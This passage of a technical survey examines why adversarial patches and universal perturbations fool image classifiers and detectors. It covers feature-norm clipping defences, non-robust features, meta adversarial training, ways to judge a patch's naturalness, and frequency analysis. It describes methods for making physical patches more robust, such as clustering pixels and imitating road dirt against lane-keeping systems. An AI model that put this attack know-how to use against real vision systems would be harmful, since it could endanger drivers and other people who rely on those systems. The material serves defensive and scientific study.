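The smallest change $r(x)$ that alters the label of a picture $x$ meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces near $x$. These directions must be related across pictures. If they were unrelated, no single vector could point towards many boundaries at once, and the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random vector that changes the label. For most ImageNet pictures, such a random vector needs an $L_2$ norm of about 20,000. The universal perturbation had a norm of only 2,000 and changed 85% of the labels given by the network CaffeNet, while random vectors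 of that length changed 10%.

To measure how closely, the group scaled the vectors $r(x)$ for $n$ pictures to length 1 and wrote them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \; \cdots \; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

The singular values of $N$ show how its columns spread over a set of perpendicular directions. Two unit vectors at an angle of 10 degrees have singular values of 1.41 and 0.12, so they lie almost entirely along one direction. At a right angle, both values are 1. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the columns lie on one line, so only one singular value is nonzero. CaffeNet is between the extremes of columns on one line and perpendicular columns. Its singular values decayed quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random unit vectors decayed slowly. Most of the directions towards the boundary therefore lie in a subspace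 with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

To test whether this subspace matters, the group drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to pictures not used to compute $N$. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random vector drawn from the whole space. Their algorithm reaches 85%, which is understandable because it searches for the best direction instead of picking one at random. A shared subspace would also explain why a few pictures are enough to compute a perturbation. A perturbation computed on 500 pictures, or one for every two ImageNet classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new pictures.

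This argument applies only partly to patches. It describes the boundary close to each picture, but a patch moves the picture much further. If a patch of 56 × 56 pixels changes each of its 9,408 colour values by 100 (a made-up but realistic figure), the norm of the change is 9,700, nearly five times that of the universal perturbation. The change also varies between pictures, because a patch replaces what was there before. In the mask notation, the change equals $\mu \odot (\delta - x)$, which still contains $x$. Finally, the singular vectors are patterns fixed in place, while a patch usually has to work in many positions. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that if a network reacts to the same directions around most pictures, a pattern confined to a small area may be able to use some of them.

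*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) makes that claim more plausible with a study of faint perturbations. Park, Wei and colleagues cut 64 random squares of 80 × 80 pixels out of a universal perturbation and tested each one alone. The squares that most often produced the target class were also those in which it was easiest to recognise, for example by the shape of a bird. They then shifted whole perturbations sideways and upwards. Perturbations made for a single image had only a chance-level effect after a shift of more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept part of their effect. So even a faint universal perturbation consists partly of local patterns that work on their own and keep some effect when moved, much as a patch must.

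### Large internal features

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, treated a network's output scores as a vector and compared the vectors for pictures, for perturbations and for the two combined. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), they found that the scores for a picture with a universal perturbation correlate strongly with the scores for the perturbation alone, and only weakly with those for the clean picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that the picture acts like noise added to it.

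Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, explain how a small patch can dominate a network's prediction. Many convolutional networks end with a grid of feature vectors, each of which depends mainly on one region of the image. Global average pooling takes the mean of these vectors, and each class's score is the inner product of that mean with the class's weight vector, so a longer feature vector has more influence on the score. A patch strongly affects only the vectors near it, so those few have to become long enough to outweigh all the others.

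Let $\tilde f_{ij}$ be the feature vector at grid position $(i,j)$ for the clean picture and $f^*_{ij}$ the change that the patch causes there. Yu and colleagues assume that the weight vectors of the original and the target class are perpendicular and about equally long, and that the features point in the most effective directions. The attack can then succeed only if

$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_{i,j} \|f^*_{ij}\| \; > \; \sum_{i,j} \|\tilde f_{ij}\|$$

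The factor $\sqrt 2$ appears because the patch can raise the target's score and lower the original's at the same time. Take a grid of 7 × 7 positions whose clean vectors all have length 1. If the patch changes 16 of the vectors equally, each change must be at least 49/(16√2), or about 2.2, long. If it changes only four, each change must be at least about 8.7 long.

The group used the measured spread of a patch's influence in a ResNet50 to estimate that the largest change should be at least 2.2 times the average clean length. This held for 99.2% of the pictures they tested, with patches covering 5% of each. The estimate assumes idealised directions that real features do not reach, so the agreement is an empirical finding and not a proof. The factor also grew with depth, from an average of 1.05 in an early part of the network to 3.39 in the last layers.

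They then added a clipping layer, which shortens every feature vector longer than $\alpha$ times the average length in its grid without changing its direction. The table gives accuracies for $\alpha = 1.1$ with patches made with Brown and colleagues' method. The attacker knew about the clipping and optimised each patch against the modified network.

| Network | Clean, unmodified | Attacked, unmodified | Clean, clipped | Attacked, clipped |
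|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 0.3% | 73.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception v3 | 77.9% | 0.4% | 74.3% | 59.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.6% | 4.7% | 65.5% | 49.5% |

This explanation has the best causal evidence of those considered here, because removing the large features removes most of the effect. It also gives "salience" a concrete meaning, the length of the feature vectors. However, it does not cover VGG16, the network that mistook the banana for a toaster, because VGG16 passes its last features through fully connected layers instead of averaging them.

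Patches tailored to one picture also produce long feature vectors. When Yu and colleagues attacked with such patches, clipping still kept accuracy at 50.6%, compared with 58.3% for universal patches under the same settings. The length of the vectors explains how a small patch can outweigh the rest of the picture. To work on many pictures, a patch must also change the features in nearly the same way each time, which the group reports for universal patches. Averaging then adds the same large vector to the features of every picture.

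Work on other architectures suggests the same. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small region of the image, and notes that a patch can fool these networks only by creating a small area of abnormally high feature values. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) identifies a feature inside robot-control models that is associated with patches, and suppresses it when a detector signals an attack.

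### Patterns that people do not see

A long feature vector has an effect only if it points towards the target class, and the network learned that direction from its training pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns.

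They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

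Suppose a feature and the label are each always +1 or −1, and they match in 80% of pictures. Their average product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. If an invisible change can give the feature the opposite sign to the label in any picture, the worst-case average is −1, and the feature is non-robust.

To find out whether such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each picture, they chose a target class, added a faint perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign it to that class, and stored the altered picture under the target label, so a photograph of a dog could be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

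| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. The last row is the hardest test because the visible content consistently predicts the wrong label. For example, every dog is labelled "cat". The network still learned enough from the faint patterns to classify normal pictures far better than chance.

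This suggests why one patch can work on many images. If a pattern appears with toasters throughout the training data, a network may treat it as evidence for "toaster" in any picture. Park and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with universal perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Training on perturbations made for single pictures gave 74.5% accuracy, while training on universal ones gave 23.2%, which is still better than chance. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. Non-robust features therefore contribute to universal attacks, but less than they do to image-specific ones.

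The group also varied the number of images used to optimise each perturbation. They kept the training settings fixed in this experiment, so the figures differ slightly from the one above.

| Pictures per perturbation | Accuracy after training on the perturbations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

As the hidden signal shrank, the perturbations became easier to recognise, though this was obvious only with about 64 or more pictures. Making one perturbation work on many pictures therefore favours visible patterns, even without a generator. This is probably because details that work only with one particular picture cancel out over many pictures, leaving what the network responds to in all of them.

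Two papers dispute how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for the possibility of such bugs, and mention a researcher who constructed some. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since useful features should be enough to learn good representations as well as predict labels.

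Ilyas and colleagues could infer that their perturbations carried non-robust features because the perturbations were too faint to change anything else. The same inference does not work for patches, which can contain any visible part of an object that fits inside them. The line between robust and non-robust features may not be sharp anyway. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many non-robust features may respond to small, highly predictive parts of real objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

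### Patches that reflect the model's training

If a patch shows what the network responds to, attacking a differently trained network should produce a different patch. The backdoored models in TrojAI are a good test because the testers knew one pattern that each model had learned, a coloured polygon planted as the backdoor's trigger. The testers looked at small patches on the sign that succeeded more than 80% of the time against these models. When the backdoor applied to the class of sign under attack, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most of them looked similar to it, even though the optimisation was not given the trigger. When the backdoor applied to other classes of sign, only 18% of the patches produced the backdoor's label.

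Metzen and colleagues compared networks trained on the same pictures by different methods. One method, adversarial training, attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the correct label anyway. This takes a lot of computation for universal patches, because the best patch changes whenever the network's weights do. Their own method, meta adversarial training, therefore keeps a stock of 1,000 patches and updates them along with the network. Each patch has a fixed target class and starts as a real picture of that class, shrunk to the size of the patch. At every training step, the program tries five patches and picks the most harmful. It improves this patch with five gradient steps, trains the network on the patched picture, and moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved version.

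The networks were tested on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The patches measured 24 × 24 pixels. The last column gives the accuracy under the strongest of several attacks.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2% |
| Adversarial, new patch for each picture | 57% | 6% |
| Adversarial, one evolving universal patch | 49% | 9% |
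| Meta adversarial, stock starts as noise | 58% | 23% |
| Meta adversarial, stock starts as real pictures | 59% | 53% |

Metzen and colleagues show the strongest patches on a photograph of a chimpanzee. Many resembled their target class. A patch against the ordinary network looked like a police van, and patches against adversarially trained networks looked like a ladybird, an orange and the skin of a fire salamander. The attacks produced no interpretable patches against the network with full meta adversarial training. These descriptions are the researchers' impressions of a few examples, and some attacks made recognisable patches more likely by starting from a real picture or removing fine detail.

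### Robust networks and recognisable patterns

The unreadable patches are unexpected because training a network to resist attacks usually makes its gradients look more meaningful to people, an observation Ilyas and colleagues credit to Tsipras and colleagues. Park and colleagues cite a similar finding by Mummadi and colleagues that universal perturbations computed on robustly trained models are much more perceptible than those for ordinary models. Attackers can also use robust classifiers as regularisers to make a patch more recognisable.

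Ilyas and colleagues explain the effect in a simplified setting with two classes whose pictures are normally distributed around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best classifier has the gradient $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on values with little variance. Robust training behaves as if the covariance were larger:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

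Here $1/\lambda$ grows with the strength of the attacks during training. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, "outline" and "grain". The class means are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), so the classes differ mostly in outline. Outline has a variance of 1 and grain a variance of 0.01. The ordinary gradient is (1, 20), which points almost entirely towards grain and lies at 76 degrees to the line between the class means. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, the gradient becomes (0.84, 1.46), and the angle shrinks to 49 degrees. An attacker who follows this robust gradient changes the outline, which is what a person would recognise, much more relative to the grain than one who follows the ordinary gradient.

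This result assumes an attacker who makes small changes to the whole picture. Meta adversarial training instead uses stored patches that start out as small pictures of the target class, and the network learns to keep the correct label when one of them appears. It therefore learns to ignore things like a small orange pasted onto a picture of a chimpanzee. So robustness to faint changes can make recognisable patterns more effective as attacks, while robustness to patches containing real objects makes them less effective. The results for two versions of the method fit this reading, since accuracy under the strongest attack was 53% when the stored patches started as real pictures and 23% when they started as noise.

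The traffic-light results are less consistent. One patch optimised against a meta-adversarially trained detector looked like traffic lights but did not make the detector miss any. When the stock of training patches had started as cropped pictures, attacks from different starting points all converged on a red and cyan pattern that barely fooled the detector.

In both experiments, the attacks on the best-defended model largely failed, which may be the simplest explanation for the odd patches. An optimiser returns an image even when it cannot find an effective patch. If an unreadable patch fools the network, it contains something the network responds to, but a failed patch may be only the image at which the optimisation stopped. A fair comparison of how patches look would need networks that the patches fool about equally often.

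## What visual coherence means and how it is measured

Metzen and colleagues relied on their own impression when they described a patch as looking like a police van. Comparing pixel-space and generator-based attacks requires firmer evidence. It also requires clearer terms, because papers use words such as "natural", "realistic" and "stealthy" for at least five different properties.

| Property | Meaning | Question for a viewer |
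|---|---|---|
| Coherent | A person can describe what the patch shows | What is this? |
| Naturalistic | The patch looks like an ordinary photograph | Could this be a photograph? |
| Disguised | The patch looks like something other than the target class | Which class does this look like? |
| Inconspicuous | The patch draws no attention in its scene | Did anything stand out? |
| Imperceptible | People cannot see the patch | Which of these two pictures contains a patch? |

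An imperceptible patch is also inconspicuous, and a disguised patch must be coherent enough to look like something. Apart from these two links, a patch can have one property without another. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023), for example, presents patches that could pass for scrawls or logos. These patches are coherent because people can describe a logo, but a logo does not look like a photograph. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to make naturalistic patches of subjects such as cats and dogs. These patches are not imperceptible, since the group prints them on T-shirts at 40 × 30 cm. The tie-dye peace sign of Brown and colleagues is disguised because it does not look like a toaster, but it is a decorative pattern rather than a naturalistic picture.

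*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) misleads lane-keeping systems with a patch on the road that imitates dust and white stains. The attack can only brighten the road in shades of grey. It also limits the brightness and size of the stains and redraws any lane lines that the patch covers. Drivers can see the stains, but the patch is meant to look ordinary enough that they ignore it.

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) comes close to true imperceptibility. The attack searches for a place in the picture where the classifier is sensitive and a busy texture hides changes from people. It then starts from the picture's own pixels and penalises visible changes. The patches cover 14% of the picture and made a ResNet50 classify it as "toaster" in 99.5% of cases. In a test with 28 people who knew machine learning, viewers picked out the altered picture only 4.2% of the time. The patches are not coherent, because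 they show no object of their own, and they are not universal, because each one blends into one part of one picture. A universal patch has no fixed background to blend into, so imperceptibility is an unrealistic goal for it.

### Classifiers as judges

Casper and colleagues test for disguise by enlarging the patch to a full image and classifying it with the attacked network. The patch passes if the network does not classify it as the target class. This test takes little compute and needs no human judgement, but any other class counts as a pass, even if the patch is a texture without a recognisable object. The patch is also designed to fool this same network, so the network may assign the target class to a patch that looks like something else to people, or assign another class to a patch that people would say resembles the target.

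The group estimates how realistic a patch looks to a person by using the confidence of a second classifier, Inception v3, in the class that the patch appears to show. This measure can be too low for a good photograph if the object belongs to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or if it fits two of them, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and the network divides its confidence. It can also be too high, because a clear drawing might get a confident label and because networks respond to patterns that people do not see. The measure probably detects coherence better than photographic realism.

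### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to measure how closely a GAN's pictures resemble real ones. They pass every image through Inception v3 and record the activations of its last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers. For each set they compute the mean $m$ of these lists and the covariance matrix $C$, which describes how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. With the subscript $w$ for the real images, the squared distance is

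$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

$\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, that gives 9 + 4 = 13. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. Heusel and colleagues found that the distance between sets of face photographs rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to one set.

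Later work has found weaknesses in this measure. The formula treats the features as normally distributed, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that Inception features of standard datasets fail normality tests. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that recognition networks learn to disregard texture, sharpness and local coherence, all of which people notice. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) optimised Inception-based scores directly and showed that they can improve without the pictures looking any better. Even so, *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between two variants of the measure and human ratings of 116 groups of distorted images.

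FID cannot score a single patch, because one image has no covariance. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images, whereas Casper and colleagues collected 250 patches for each method they compared. A set of 250 can vary in at most 249 independent directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space, so its covariance matrix is a poor estimate. FID also depends on the reference set. In an ablation in *NatADiff* (2025), which makes adversarial images with a diffusion model, one change to the attack slightly worsened FID against one reference set and improved it against another. If the reference set consists of photographs, convincing logos will score badly even if passers-by would ignore them.

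### Asking people

Asking people is the most direct way to find out how a patch looks, but many researchers don't do it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Of the 20 that described their attack as natural or stealthy, 11 offered no experiment to support the description, and only five tested it on people.

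Studies that use human judges often measure different properties. Lin and colleagues showed participants examples of what they meant by "naturalistic", then asked them to judge each patch, shown outside any scene, as natural or unnatural. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) calls a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people think it blends naturally into the scene, which is closer to inconspicuousness. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated the naturalness of road signs with adversarial damage that imitates ordinary wear. A high score in one of these studies is weak evidence of how the same patch would score in another.

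Li and colleagues also showed that viewing conditions affect how natural an attack looks. They rendered 2,688 pictures of vehicles in a driving simulator, some with adversarial patterns on the bodywork, and had 126 people view pictures for 2.5 seconds each and rate their naturalness on a five-point scale. Even the most natural of the five attacks averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for unaltered vehicles. Changing the lighting, distance or angle could raise an attack's rating by up to 35%. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural from ten metres away, so a study with a single viewpoint could have ranked either one higher.

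An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. Attacks seemed less natural when people's gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle, which suggests that naturalness and inconspicuousness are related in practice. However, one of the five attacks was designed to escape human attention, and participants' gaze patterns for it were no different from those for the others. This is a reason for caution about *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021), which uses computed saliency maps instead of measuring human attention.

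### SCOOTER

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a careful procedure for studies of this kind and uses it to evaluate six attacks. Three recolour the picture and three alter it with a diffusion model. None is a patch attack, so the results do not show how people see patches, but the procedure is still a good model for patch studies.

Participants first took a colour-blindness test and had to identify the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 adversarial ones, in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six attention checks were mixed in, and anyone who failed two was excluded. In the first experiment, the analysis included only 74 of the 128 people invited. Across all six experiments, 346 people gave 34,600 ratings.

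Fazlija and colleagues also use a stricter statistical standard than usual, requiring positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other. An ordinary significance test tests for a difference, but failing to find one may only mean that there were too few raters. For example, if the data were compatible with any difference between −0.2 and 0.4 points, an ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the attack would not pass. It would pass if the range were 0.05 to 0.15.

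None of the six attacks came close. The last column gives the Fréchet distance to the real photographs, computed with features from DINOv2, a newer network than Inception.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real pictures | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
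| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings of the altered pictures. It puts Natural Color Fool first, although that attack often covers pictures in garish colours and people found it the easiest to spot. Set size may explain part of the reversal. The comparison used only successful attacks on 2,966 photographs, which left about 2,700 pictures for Natural Color Fool but only about 240 for AdvPP, and small sets tend to inflate the distance.

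The group tried two other substitutes for human raters. The first, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, gave negative ratings to at least 89% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found most convincing. It cost about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for a human study, so such a model could weed out obvious failures cheaply. The second was a set of 15 measures that compare each altered picture with its original, and even the best of them rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings.

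A patch study would need a different baseline. People can see a sticker whether or not it is adversarial, so the fair comparison is with pictures that contain an ordinary sticker of the same size. Li and colleagues did something similar by including vehicles with harmless painted designs.

### A crane that the network calls a pufferfish

One patch by Casper and colleagues is hard to classify under any of these measures. It depicts a crane but makes the attacked network output "pufferfish". The group considers the crane unmistakable, and the network classifies the patch as a crane when it fills the whole image, but they concede that its colours and patterning also resemble those of a pufferfish.

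During an attack the patch covers only a sixteenth of the picture, so it is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as in the test for disguise. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail first. For example, averaging every block of 4 × 4 pixels into one turns a black line one pixel wide on a white background light grey, because only four of the 16 pixels in each block along the line are black. A coloured area 40 pixels wide keeps its colour. The details that make the patch look like a crane may likewise fade while the pufferfish-like colouring remains. Casper and colleagues suspect that the patch exploits this effect. Their test for disguise cannot detect it, because the test enlarges the patch.

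Whether the patch is disguised also depends on what the viewer knows. The group points out that finding traces of a pufferfish after being told to expect one is very different from recognising them unprompted. A better test would show the patch, at the size used in the attack, to people who do not know the target class and ask them what they see. Until someone runs this test, the patch counts as disguised in close-up, but we do not know whether it is disguised at the size used in the attack.

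Even if those viewers did see a pufferfish, Casper and colleagues' own definition and results suggest that the patch could still be adversarial, at least for classifiers. They count an attack as successful if the network's classification differs from a person's, and most people would still describe a photograph of a bee with a small pufferfish sticker as a photograph of a bee. However, they also write that a patch is "arguably not adversarial" to the extent that it resembles its target class, presumably because the network would be identifying something that is really in the picture.

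An ordinary picture of the target class is a very weak attack, as Brown and colleagues found with their toaster picture. When Casper and colleagues used real pictures of the target class as patches, the network's average confidence in that class was 0.0024, barely above the 0.001 expected if it rated all classes equally. This figure is an average over many classes, so the right control for the crane patch would be real pufferfish photographs of the same size. Casper and colleagues wanted to help people learn what kinds of realistic features mislead a network. The crane patch's resemblance to a pufferfish does make it less useful for that purpose, because people would already expect pufferfish colours to suggest a pufferfish.

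The objection is stronger for object detectors, because a detector that draws a box marked "pufferfish" around a picture of a pufferfish has hardly made a mistake. The camellia in *Dynamic Deception* is a borderline case. The paper requires a disguise to look natural and be describable without resembling the target class. However, the group chose the flower because it looks like a stop sign, which strengthened the attack but weakened the disguise.

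## Frequency content: fine detail and broad shapes

The crane in the crane patch may be visible only in close-up, because shrinking a picture removes fine detail before broad areas of colour. The Fourier transform makes this distinction measurable by expressing a picture as a sum of striped patterns, each a smooth wave of light and dark across the whole picture. Every wave has a direction, a frequency (the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture), a strength, and a phase, which fixes where the light stripes lie. Low-frequency waves supply broad shapes and gradual shading, while high-frequency waves supply grain, fine texture and the sharpness of edges.

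For a greyscale picture $x$ of $M \times N$ pixels, the transform is

$$\hat{x}_{u,v} = \sum_{a=0}^{M-1} \sum_{b=0}^{N-1} x_{a,b} \, e^{-2\pi i \left(\frac{ua}{M} + \frac{vb}{N}\right)}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ count the cycles down and across the picture. Each $\hat{x}_{u,v}$ is a complex number whose size gives the strength of one wave and whose angle gives its phase. The entry with $u = v = 0$ is the sum of all pixel values, so it is proportional to the average brightness. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the finest stripes change at every pixel, which makes 112 cycles. A colour picture has one transform for each colour channel.

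Two rows of four pixels, each with two white (1) and two black (0), show what the transform separates. The row 1, 0, 1, 0 is an average of 0.5 plus a wave with two cycles, the highest frequency four pixels can hold. The row 1, 1, 0, 0 has the same average plus a wave with one cycle, so the two rows differ only in frequency.

### The spectrum of natural images

A wave's power is the square of its strength. In photographs of natural scenes, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency, so a wave with 100 cycles has about a hundredth of the power of one with 10. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* tests this on a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, cut into 15 squares of 512 × 512 pixels, and finds an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies. Other scenes deviate from the $1/f^2$ pattern. *Nature in motion* gives exponents of 0.8 to 1.6 for the fall in strength,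 averaging about 1.2. The corresponding exponents for power are twice as large, from 1.6 to 3.2.

*A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* connects the law with scale invariance, meaning that zooming in or out reveals similar structure. A short calculation shows the connection. The number of different waves with a frequency near $f$ grows in proportion to $f$, so the energy between $f$ and $2f$ is proportional to

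$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{1}{r^2} \, 2\pi r \, dr = 2\pi \ln 2$$

The result does not depend on $f$, so every doubling of frequency contributes the same amount of energy. In a picture 224 pixels wide, counting frequencies from 1 to 112 cycles, the finest doubling (56 to 112 cycles) holds about 15% of the energy under the $1/f^2$ law and 75% under a flat spectrum, which has equal power at all frequencies. A pattern with a flat spectrum therefore looks like grain, even though it also contains broad shapes.

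Faint adversarial perturbations have a nearly flat frequency spectrum. In *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*, Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019) added up the energy, from the lowest frequency outwards, of 5,000 images and of perturbations computed from them by repeated gradient steps. The images' energy lay mostly at low frequencies, while the perturbations' energy was spread almost evenly across frequencies.

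### Why pixel gradients contain so much fine detail

The attack loss depends only on the model's output, so nothing in it makes a perturbation or patch follow the $1/f^2$ law. Most of the available waves have high spatial frequencies. Even a gradient that weighted every wave equally would put three quarters of its energy into the highest octave, which runs from half the maximum frequency to the maximum.

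The network's structure also adds high-frequency content to the gradient. Many convolutional networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the position that held this value receives the block's whole gradient and the other positions receive none. With blocks of two and a gradient of 1 for each block, the result can be 1, 0, 1, 0. Average pooling would spread the same gradient evenly, as 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compares the two in a ResNet50 and finds more high-frequency power in the gradients with max pooling. Skipping positions between blocks strengthens the effect. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) likewise attributes the fine noise in optimised adversarial images to a grid pattern that grows as the gradient passes back through successive layers.

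*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) gives a more general argument by proving that taking a gradient acts as a high-pass filter, which strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones, and that averaging over altered inputs acts as a low-pass filter. For example, the slope of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega \cos(\omega x)$, so a ripple ten times as rapid contributes ten times as much to the slope. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why gradient pictures from common networks look grainy. However, $\omega$ here describes how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, not how narrow the stripes in a picture are. The theorem therefore explains why gradients are erratic, but explaining why they are grainy requires a further link, such as the pooling effect.

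### What shrinking, distance, printing and compression remove

If a program halves the width of a row by averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels, 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 0.5, 0.5, which is plain grey. The row 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes 1, 0 and keeps its full contrast, but if the same pattern starts one pixel later, as 0, 1, 1, 0, the result is again 0.5, 0.5. Stripes four pixels wide keep their contrast even when shifted, so 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. A pattern survives reliably only if its stripes are wider than one pixel of the smaller picture.

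Moving a patch away from the camera has the same effect as shrinking it. Suppose a patch 40 cm wide fills 200 pixels of a camera image at 2 metres. At 9 metres it fills about 44, and each pixel averages the light from 9 mm of the patch instead of 2 mm, so stripes 2 mm wide merge into a single colour. Printing loses more detail, because printers and cameras reproduce abrupt changes between tiny dots poorly.

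In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these losses by making patches coarser. At every optimisation step, their program groups the pixels into clusters, gives each cluster a single colour, and passes the gradient back through the grouping. They attacked the person detector YOLOv2 and compared their patches with the one by Thys and colleagues.

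| Patch | AP of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 92.2% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues, rerun without the printability term | 44.6% |
| Original patch of Thys and colleagues | 25.0% |
| 4,000 clusters | 22.2% |
| 3,600 clusters | 16.3% |

Like the rerun, the clustered patches lack the printability term, so the rerun is the closest comparison. The clustered patches clearly beat it. Their lead over the original patch is less certain, since two similar cluster settings differ by almost six points. Very coarse patches, with fewer than about 1,000 clusters, were much less effective. In physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of cardboard figures at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The clustered patches did better at most distances, but all the patches tended to become less effective as the camera moved away.

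JPEG compression removes fine detail in another way. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and writes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. With a step of 50, a fine pattern of strength 20 rounds to zero, while one of strength 200 is unchanged. This is why compression can erase a faint perturbation but leave much of a patch.

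Random shifts during optimisation need not remove fine detail. Moving 1, 0, 1, 0 by one pixel gives 0, 1, 0, 1, and a convolutional filter that detects alternating pixels responds to both rows. The pattern blurs only when the shift is a fraction of a pixel, because the program then has to average neighbouring pixels. The patch of Casper and colleagues fits this account, since it kept its fine texture even though the optimisation averaged over positions.

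*Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* nevertheless reports that small random transformations limit high-frequency gradients. Both observations can be true. The grid pattern caused by pooling stays fixed relative to the network, so it falls on different pixels each time the patch moves, and averaging over these positions should cancel much of it. Fine texture that the network's filters respond to moves with the patch, so it remains. Rotation and rescaling also blur the patch slightly, which favours coarser patterns.

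### Are faint perturbations mostly fine detail?

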